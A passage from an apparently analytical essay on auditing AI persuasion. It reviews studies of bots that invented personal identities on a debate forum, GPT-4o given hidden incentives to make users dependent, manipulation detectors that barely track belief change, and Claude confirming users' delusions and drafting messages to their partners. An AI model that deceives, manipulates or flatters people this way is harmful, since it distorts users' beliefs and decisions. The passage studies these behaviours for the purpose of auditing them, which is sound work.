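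The claims the bots made about themselves are much stronger evidence of deception. A program has no profession, family or past, so all of these claims were false. If the labels are right, nearly two-thirds of the comments also appealed to invented personal experience. An auditor usually has to check facts to establish deception, but here only needs to know that a machine wrote the text.

Jaidka and Ahmed also compare the bots with people, using earlier studies of human counter-arguments on the forum. In those studies, most comments made no appeal to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. Agreement and disagreement were about equally common. The bots appealed to authority in nearly every comment, cited outside sources more often than experience, and disagreed more than they agreed. The human figures come from other threads, so differences in subject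 could explain part of the contrast. Jaidka and Ahmed say a comparison within the same threads is still needed.

The counts of mental shortcuts are harder to interpret. The most common cue, found in 44% of comments, was a vivid case used in place of evidence about how common something is. Confirmation bias came fifth of eight, at 24%, although Jaidka and Ahmed single it out as especially prevalent. Two annotators checked 400 of these labels and accepted about 95%, but they were correcting the model's answers rather than labelling from scratch, which tends to raise agreement. An earlier round of checks on the same sample had also helped to refine the instructions.

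A corpus like this can show how agents try to persuade people when they have few restraints. Jaidka and Ahmed did not link the tactics to deltas, so the corpus cannot show which ones worked. The release also does not identify which model or experimental condition produced each comment, so nobody can use it to compare GPT-4o with Claude, or personalised replies with generic ones. Some of the tactics may also be common only because the language model that picked the winning drafts tended to choose them.

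### Whether it is fair to reuse the comments

The forum's members never agreed to the experiment, and the researchers who ran it promised not to publish. One could object that a later paper by other researchers gives the experiment the scientific value it was supposed to lose. If others can always publish the original team's withheld findings, the next team has less reason to ask for consent.

Jaidka and Ahmed argue that ignoring the episode would not make such systems less dangerous, and that rules for them should rest on documented behaviour. They treat their study as exempt from ethics review because machines wrote the comments and the data contain no personally identifiable information. Their analysis exposes nobody to anything new, and Reddit allowed the moderators to release the archive. The forum's members also have an interest in learning what the bots did to them. On balance, counting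 the tactics in the bots' comments seems fair.

But the exemption is less secure than it looks, because the bots were replying to particular people and sometimes quoted them. Some comments also relied on guesses about the poster's age, ethnicity or politics. Anyone who searches for a sentence from the archive may find the thread and the person. Researchers who reuse the comments should therefore publish counts, paraphrase examples and leave out links to threads.

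The most scientifically useful studies would also rely more on members' own writing. Researchers would have to analyse it to learn which tactics earned deltas, or to compare bots with humans in the same threads. Because these members had already objected to being studied, such a project should go through ethics review and let them opt out, even though their posts are public.

### Looking for persuasion inside a model

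Instead of asking a language model to label a text, an auditor can inspect the numbers the model computes while reading it. These numbers, called activations, form a long list $h$ at each word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns the list into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for examples with the label and low for the others.

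Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes of this kind on a small Llama model, using roughly 100 synthetic examples per label. They then tested the probes on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, counting a donation as successful persuasion. The original collection had too few conversations in which persuasion failed, so GPT-4.1 wrote more.

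The probe distinguished success from failure best around the middle of these conversations, when people usually said whether they would donate. In dialogues between language models, it did best in the last turn or two, when the simulated person decided. A probe can therefore help an auditor find the decisive moment in a long transcript, and it runs much faster than a prompted model. But much of what it detects is the target announcing a decision, which is different from predicting one. It also cannot distinguish people the conversation persuaded from people who would have donated anyway.

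Politeness also raised the probe's estimates when the person had not agreed. In one conversation, the estimated probability of persuasion dropped sharply when the person refused and said they chose their own charities, then rose again when the two wished each other a nice day. The probe might similarly overestimate persuasion when a customer politely ends a chat with the savings adviser.

Probes for rhetorical strategy are harder to assess, because the right answer is unclear. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly on whether a passage appealed to logic, emotion or credibility, with a kappa of 0.33. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore compared the probe with another language model's labels, so its good score shows only that it matches those labels.

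The probed Llama model was reading conversations that other models or people had written, so its activations do not show what the persuader was computing. An auditor with access to the savings adviser's own model could train a probe on that model's activations and look for signs of a goal that the text conceals. Jaipersaud and colleagues expect probes to be most useful on a persuading model while it runs, but they did not test this.

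### Measured belief shifts in PUPPET

To test whether any of these signals track belief change, researchers need conversations with measured effects. Shen and colleagues released a collection of these, called PUPPET, in March 2026. It contains the conversations of the 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice.

Each participant chose a question, such as what to do about loneliness, and gave a rating from 0 to 100 to a related statement, such as that AI can provide emotional support. After five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o, the participant rated the statement again. In the loneliness scenario, the harmful version gave GPT-4o a hidden incentive to make the person dependent on the chatbot, the prosocial version gave it a hidden incentive to encourage healthier ways of coping, and the neutral version gave it no hidden incentive. Each version came with or without the participant's personal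 profile, which makes six conditions. In the harmful and prosocial versions, the program offered GPT-4o three randomly drawn tactics at every turn, such as guilt, scarcity or an appeal to authority, and GPT-4o could use one or none.

Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. Much of this movement cancelled out, so the average net shift was only about 3 points. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the belief it favoured.

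Shen and colleagues then ran the prompts from several existing manipulation detectors on all the conversations. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief shift. With over 1,000 conversations, chance could hide a true correlation of at most 0.1 for these eight. The ninth score, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. These weak correlations fit DeepMind's finding that the frequency of manipulative cues did not reliably predict success.

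Unreliable labels may account for some of the gap. Two trained annotators who labelled tactics in a sample of turns agreed on only 55% of them. But such errors would weaken a strong correlation without eliminating it.

The low correlations also don't mean that manipulation is harmless. Suppose it moves people 5 points further on average, and a detector identifies it without a single mistake. Four of the six conditions were manipulative, and individual shifts have a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the correlation between detector and shift would be

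$$\frac{5 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3}}}{22} \approx 0.11$$

Even with a perfect detector, an auditor could find the conversations that broke the rules but not the ones that changed someone's beliefs most, because the amount people change their beliefs varies so much for other reasons.

### Asking a language model to predict the shift

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict the participant's second rating directly from the statement, the first rating and the transcript. Subtracting the first rating from this prediction gives a predicted shift.

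| Predictor | Correlation with measured shift | Average miss, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |
| "No change" for everyone | none | 15.7 | about −3 |

The correlations are far higher than those of the detectors, but they help little with individual customers. Always predicting no change would have given an average error of 15.7 points (last row, calculated from the measured shifts), and only GPT-4o clearly did better. Adding the participants' profiles made little difference, except for DeepSeek, whose correlation rose to 0.42. All four models are old, and newer ones may do better.

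Shen and colleagues call the biases modest, which is fair on a 100-point scale. But they matter more to an auditor who wants the average shift, because Llama's bias of 2.8 points makes the estimate nearly double the true average of about 3.

The correlations themselves may owe less to the conversation than they appear to. The predicted and the measured shift both come from subtracting the same first rating. People who start near 100 have little room to rise, and someone who set the first slider carelessly high will tend to come down later. Suppose first and second ratings vary equally and have a correlation of $c$ with each other. A lazy predictor that guesses the same final rating for everyone then achieves a correlation with the true shift of

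$$\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

If $c$ is 0.6, this is 0.45. With a standard deviation of 25 points in each rating, the shifts would have a standard deviation of about 22, as in PUPPET. So a predictor that ignored the conversation might do about as well as GPT-4o. Comparing GPT-4o with a predictor that sees only the first rating would be the easiest way to find out how much the transcripts improve its predictions, but Shen and colleagues report no such comparison.

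### Correcting predictions with a few ratings

A predictor that is inaccurate for individuals and biased on average can still be useful if the auditor measures its bias. In prediction-powered inference, the auditor predicts the belief shift for many conversations, measures it for a few, and uses those measurements to correct the average prediction. The previous section's calibration of simulated answers serves a similar purpose, but here the conversations are real.

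Let $Y_i$ be the measured shift and $f_i$ the predicted one in $n$ rated conversations, and let $\tilde f_j$ be the predicted shift in $N$ unrated ones. The estimate of the average shift is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose the auditor has 5,000 unrated conversations with the savings adviser, and the model predicts an average shift of 11 points towards the fund. In 200 rated conversations, the model predicts an average shift of 12 points, but the customers actually shifted by 9. The model overestimates the shift by 3 points, so the corrected estimate for the unrated conversations is 8. If the rated conversations are a random sample from the same population as the unrated ones, a bad predictor makes the corrected estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

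The auditor can do better by deciding how much to rely on the predictions. With a weight $\lambda$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right)$$

A weight of 0 ignores the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the first formula. If there are far more unrated conversations than rated ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

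$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right)$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the measured and predicted shifts and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, and it then equals

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

Without predictions, the variance of the estimated mean would be $\sigma_Y^2/n$. For the same precision, the auditor therefore needs a fraction $\rho^2$ fewer ratings, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and ratings. A correlation of 0.436 reduces the number by $0.436^2$, or about 19%, so about 650 ratings with predictions give the same precision as 800 without them. Halving the number requires a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, which is well above any correlation in PUPPET.

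Judging by the size of Llama's errors in PUPPET, using its predictions at a weight of 1 would save only about 6% of the ratings, because the predictions vary too widely. A weight of around 0.55 would save the full 19%. That saving falls to 15% when there are only four unrated conversations for each rated one.

### Choosing the right correlation

The 0.436 in this example is Llama's ordinary correlation, the kind the formula requires. GPT-4o's ordinary correlation was 0.460, which gives a saving of 21%. GPT-4o's rank correlation also happens to be 0.436, but rank correlation compares only the order of the shifts, so it is not a reliable guide to the variance of an average.

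The correlation must also be measured on the conversations whose average the auditor wants. Across models and the six conditions of PUPPET, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.54, which corresponds to savings of 3% to 29%. To estimate the effect of the bank's instruction, the auditor should correct the averages for the instructed and neutral advisers separately, each with its own ratings, because a single correction for both could create a false difference. Llama's errors, for example, were larger when the hidden incentive was harmful than when it was prosocial, because it overestimated how much people's beliefs had changed.

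An auditor who has collected the first rating can use it to make the estimate more precise without a language model. In the example of the lazy predictor, the first rating alone explains 20% of the variation in shifts. If adding the model's prediction raises that to 25%, the ratings needed drop from 80% of the original number to 75%, a further reduction of only about 6%. Saved chats from the bank's website have no first rating, because nobody asked those customers what they thought beforehand. A model that has to predict their shifts from the text alone may well do worse than the models in PUPPET did.

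Collecting fewer ratings also doesn't reduce the number of people exposed, because every transcript, rated or not, comes from someone who talked to the agent. In a study with volunteers, moving a slider twice adds almost nothing to the effect of the conversation, so the auditor might as well ask everyone, and the method saves nothing. The auditor can't enlarge the sample with transcripts from simulated customers either, because the correction was measured on real customers and the predictor may make quite different mistakes on simulated ones.

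The method avoids exposing more people to persuasion only when the unrated conversations would have happened anyway. Even then, the auditor has to ask some customers for ratings, and those who agree may not be typical. If customers who felt pressured leave before the second rating slider appears, the correction will be based on those who didn't feel pressured.

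## What records of ordinary use can show

People already talk to AI systems about their money, health and marriages, and the companies that run these systems keep the conversations, at least for a while. An auditor can study these records without exposing anyone to anything new. The records show how people behave when they are not taking part in a study. They also cover people and situations that a study with volunteers has to leave out, such as customers in debt, decisions about a lifetime's savings, and customers who have talked to an AI adviser for months.

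That last advantage also creates an ethical problem. A customer who told the savings adviser about her divorce did so to get help with her money, and a line in the terms of use is weak consent to research. The main risk to her is a loss of privacy.

### One and a half million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's consumer chatbot, Claude.ai, during one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, wanted to know how often talking to Claude might leave people "disempowered", meaning that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

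A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to a doctor who could disempower a patient, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, though a good doctor doesn't do so.

The researchers used Clio, a privacy-preserving analysis tool, to study patterns of behaviour without reading through individual users' chats. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of potential, and described what Claude and the user had done. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of verbatim quotations.

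| Potential for | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

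The approximate rates in Anthropic's summary of the study are low, but at the rate given for severely distorted beliefs, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such conversations.

With 1.5 million conversations, the rates have very little sampling error, but the grading may add a good deal of error. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that called every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones. If Opus wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of a rate of 1 in 1,300. The first filter also lost slightly over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would lower the rates. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

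The differences between topics are large enough that a fair amount of error would not erase them. In the paper, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. (Anthropic's summary gives slightly higher figures for the first three.) Software accounted for around 40% of all conversations, so an overall average would have hidden most of the problem. The rate for business and finance was only about 1.2%, but this is little guide to the savings adviser, because the study covered a general assistant that no bank had told to push a fund.

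The most common way Claude might have distorted users' beliefs was by agreeing with them, while outright fabrication was rare. In some of the severe cases, users described a plot against them and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In other conversations, Claude declared a user's partner toxic, or wrote complete messages to a partner that the user seemed to send unchanged. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for these answers and that Claude was not pushing them in any direction. An auditor who searched for guilt-tripping or false deadlines would have missed most of these cases.

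Users also tended to like these conversations. Anthropic keeps the text of conversations that users rate with a thumbs up or down, and the researchers analysed over 500,000 of them. Those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgement, often with regret, but above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. A bank that relies on satisfaction scores to spot a bad adviser could therefore miss one whose misled customers are among the most satisfied.

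### Why potential is not effect

The researchers did not measure anyone's beliefs before or after a conversation, and they had no control condition. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are spying on him, and Claude tells him he is right. The transcript could look much the same whether he had been about to drop the idea or had been certain of it for years. It also can't show what he would have done without Claude. He might have phoned a friend who calmed him down, or found a forum that made him worse.

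Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the potential had been realised, such as a user who wrote "you've opened my eyes" or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of an adopted false belief in 0.048% of conversations and of an action at odds with the user's values in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell Claude. That is plausible, but the signs can also be false positives, since a user who thanks Claude for opening his eyes may already have held the belief.

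The lack of a control condition also makes it hard to say who is at risk. Disempowerment potential was more common when users seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it, but this doesn't show that vulnerable people are easier to influence. They may bring more personal decisions to Claude, and in a conversation with 200 messages, both vulnerability and bad advice have more chances to appear.

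### Using a staggered update as a comparison

The same problem arises with changes over time. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. But different users may have started leaving ratings, or people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The rise also continued for months after the release. Sharma and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the rise to any single cause.

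It would have helped to have a group of similar users who kept the old models over the same months. Companies sometimes create such a group without meaning to, when they give an update to some customers before others. Suppose the bank installs a new version of its savings adviser in its northern region at the start of March and in the south three months later. The auditor counts the share of customers who moved money into the bank's fund:

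| Region | December to February | March to May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (new version from March) | 6.0% | 9.0% | +3.0 points |
| South (old version throughout) | 5.0% | 6.5% | +1.5 points |

Customers in the south moved more money too, perhaps because the stock market was rising. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts their change from the change in the north:

$$(9.0 - 6.0) - (6.5 - 5.0) = 1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

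The method assumes that, without the update, the share would have changed by the same amount in both regions, even if it started at different levels. The auditor can't observe this directly but can check whether the share changed by similar amounts in both regions in earlier quarters. If the north had already been gaining one point per quarter on the south, the update would probably account for only half a point. Even if the earlier changes matched, something else that happened at the same time as the update, such as an advertising campaign in the north, could have caused the difference.

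The auditor should count all customers in each region, including those who never open the chat. If the new version attracts more people who were already thinking of buying the fund, an auditor who compared only chat users would mistake their purchases for the effect of persuasion.

If each percentage comes from 10,000 customers who decide independently, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 0.5 to 2.5 points. This interval is too narrow, because customers in one region share the same local news and branch managers, and two regions are too few to show how much these regional differences affect the result. An update that reached 20 regions at different times would be much more informative.

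Even then, the auditor would learn only what the update changed. The comparison would miss any steering present both before and after the update, just as a comparison of paired accounts misses any steering common to both accounts.

### Surveys and donated chat histories

Bank records show what customers did with their money but not what they believed. To measure beliefs, the auditor could send the same short, voluntary survey to random customers in both regions, before and after the update. Perhaps only 8% would answer, and they would not be typical. But if they are untypical in the same way in both regions and both periods, most of the bias cancels out when the auditor subtracts one region's change from the other's. It would not cancel out if the new adviser irritated some customers in the north so much that they stopped answering the bank's surveys.

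Auditors can also ask people to donate their own chat histories. A donated history could show someone returning to the same worry for six months, possibly with chatbots from several companies, whereas Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation. Donors can give informed consent, answer questions, and let a researcher read the actual words, which makes their histories the best material for checking an automated grader.

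Donors choose what to give, though, and many will delete embarrassing conversations, which are often the ones that matter for the audit. They also can't consent for the partner or colleague they discussed, so researchers should remove those people's details before anyone else reads the text.

Donated histories have no control condition. Researchers could get closer to one by recruiting donors in advance, asking them the same questions every month, and comparing donors who received an update early with those who received it late.

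### When a product test becomes an experiment on people

The bank could avoid the uncertainty about regional trends by choosing at random who gets the new version first. Companies constantly compare designs this way and call it A/B testing, but a test that assigns people at random and measures what they then believe or do is an experiment on people. It is harder to say when such a test needs their consent and an independent review.

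The law mostly leaves companies to decide how they experiment on their users. The US federal rules on human subjects apply mainly to research that the government funds or conducts, and they define research as systematic work intended to produce generalisable knowledge. A bank that experiments only to sell more of its fund falls outside them. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this changed the emotional tone of their own posts. The published paper treated acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent, and many researchers and users objected once they read it.

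Defenders of such tests argue that a company may give either version to everyone without asking, so giving each version to half of its customers can't be worse. This argument is convincing only when both versions are acceptable. If the bank wants to know whether customers understand fees better from a table or a chart, requiring signed consent would protect no one. But if it tests whether an invented deadline sells more of the fund, it is deceiving half of its customers, and a plan to deceive all of them would not excuse that.

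Review should also be more likely when the bank's purpose is to learn how to change people's minds, since it can use what it learns on every later customer. The same applies when customers could foreseeably suffer a loss they can't easily reverse. Review shouldn't depend on whether the results are published, because a company could then escape scrutiny by keeping its results secret.

### Who holds the records and who can see them

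Aggregation protects users from curious staff and from readers who might recognise them in a published example, but it also hides much of what an outside auditor needs. The auditor can't regrade a conversation to check the model's grade, and Sharma and colleagues noticed that the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts. Such tools usually also leave out very small groups, since a summary of three people's chats could identify them. If the savings adviser pressed eight recently widowed customers into the same unsuitable fund, the summaries might never show it. Because the auditor doesn't know who the customers are, nobody can warn them.

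In the Claude study, Anthropic made the chatbot, held the records, employed some of the researchers and used one of its models to grade the behaviour of others. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and a company looking for flattering results would be unlikely to have published them. Anthropic has released the grading prompts, so other companies can run the same analysis, but outsiders cannot repeat it on the original conversations.

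An auditor could still test such a system without reading anyone's chats. They could open ordinary accounts, hold 50 conversations whose correct grades they know, and ask the company how many its system flagged. They could also write their own grading prompt, have the company run it, and receive only the counts. If they need to read real conversations, they could do so on the company's premises, with names removed and the permission of the people involved.

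A commercial agent's records may be split between two companies. For the savings adviser, the bank has the chats, its own hidden instructions to the agent, and the customers' later transactions. The developer of the underlying model may keep the chats briefly or not at all, and doesn't see what customers did with their money. An auditor therefore needs the bank's cooperation more than the developer's.

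Outside researchers have few legal ways to force either company to cooperate. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A very popular chatbot might qualify insofar as it works as a search engine, but an adviser on a bank's website would not. The EU's AI Act gives access powers to public authorities, not to researchers in general. Financial regulators can also demand records, and European banks must keep communications about clients' investment orders for at least five years. In the United States, no federal law gives researchers a general right to see companies' chat logs.

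Customers have a stronger claim to these records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a customer can ask the bank for a copy of the personal data it holds about her and then donate it. The copy should normally include her chats, but it would not include the adviser's hidden instructions.

### Does laboratory persuasion appear in ordinary life?

If AI systems persuade people in ordinary life as well as they do in experiments, public records should show some trace of it. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether they do, but they mostly accept the laboratory results. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) first reported one of these, the AI Security Institute's finding that AI beats expert human persuaders in conversation.

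Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion has not shown up in practice, mainly citing the American midterm elections. He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If AI persuasion had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. In his view, people are easier to persuade in experiments because participants have volunteered their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

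Simon (2026) reaches a milder conclusion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He accepts that AI can persuade, but thinks getting people's attention is harder, and changing a settled view harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. The saving is useful for a campaign but not revolutionary.

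An agent's effect on a population depends on how many people it reaches and how much it changes each of them. Even a substantial total effect may be too small to detect in the available data. Much of Tadepalli's evidence concerns reach. He notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on influence operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and that many operations wrote replies to their own posts because nobody else did. This shows that the operations failed to find an audience, but not how an audience would have reacted.

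The election results are weak evidence about the size of the effect. A campaign advertisement made with AI is still a static message, and Simon reports that in the largest British experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons. The results are consistent with the advertisements gaining the Republicans one point and other polling errors accounting for the remaining five.

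Tadepalli's best example is a campaign that used a chatbot to canvass voters by text message, because this resembles the experiments. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. In the 2024 election experiment, about one in 25 American participants said afterward that they would vote differently. If the campaign had texted a million people and its chatbot had worked equally well, 680 of the 17,000 who replied would have changed their vote. That is 0.07% of those targeted, which is too few for any poll or election result to reveal. The low response rate explains why the campaign had little influence, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot persuaded the people who replied.

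It is also unclear whether participants in experiments are persuadable only because they don't care. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. Linch still gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of influence in the real world, and guesses that its overall persuasive ability lies between that of a median person and that of a median professional. This guess is reasonable if persuasion includes winning attention and building relationships, but it is a poor guide to what an agent can do once someone is listening.

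A campaign could measure that separately by waiting for people to reply to its texts and then randomly assigning them to a persuasive or a neutral chatbot. About 2,500 people in each group would be enough to detect a change of four percentage points. If the campaign instead chose at random whom to text, it would need over eight million voters in each group to reliably detect a change of 0.07 percentage points, even if it could see how everyone voted.

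Many agents do not have to win their users' attention. Claude's users ask it what to do about their marriages, and customers who open a chat with the savings adviser often have money to move that day.
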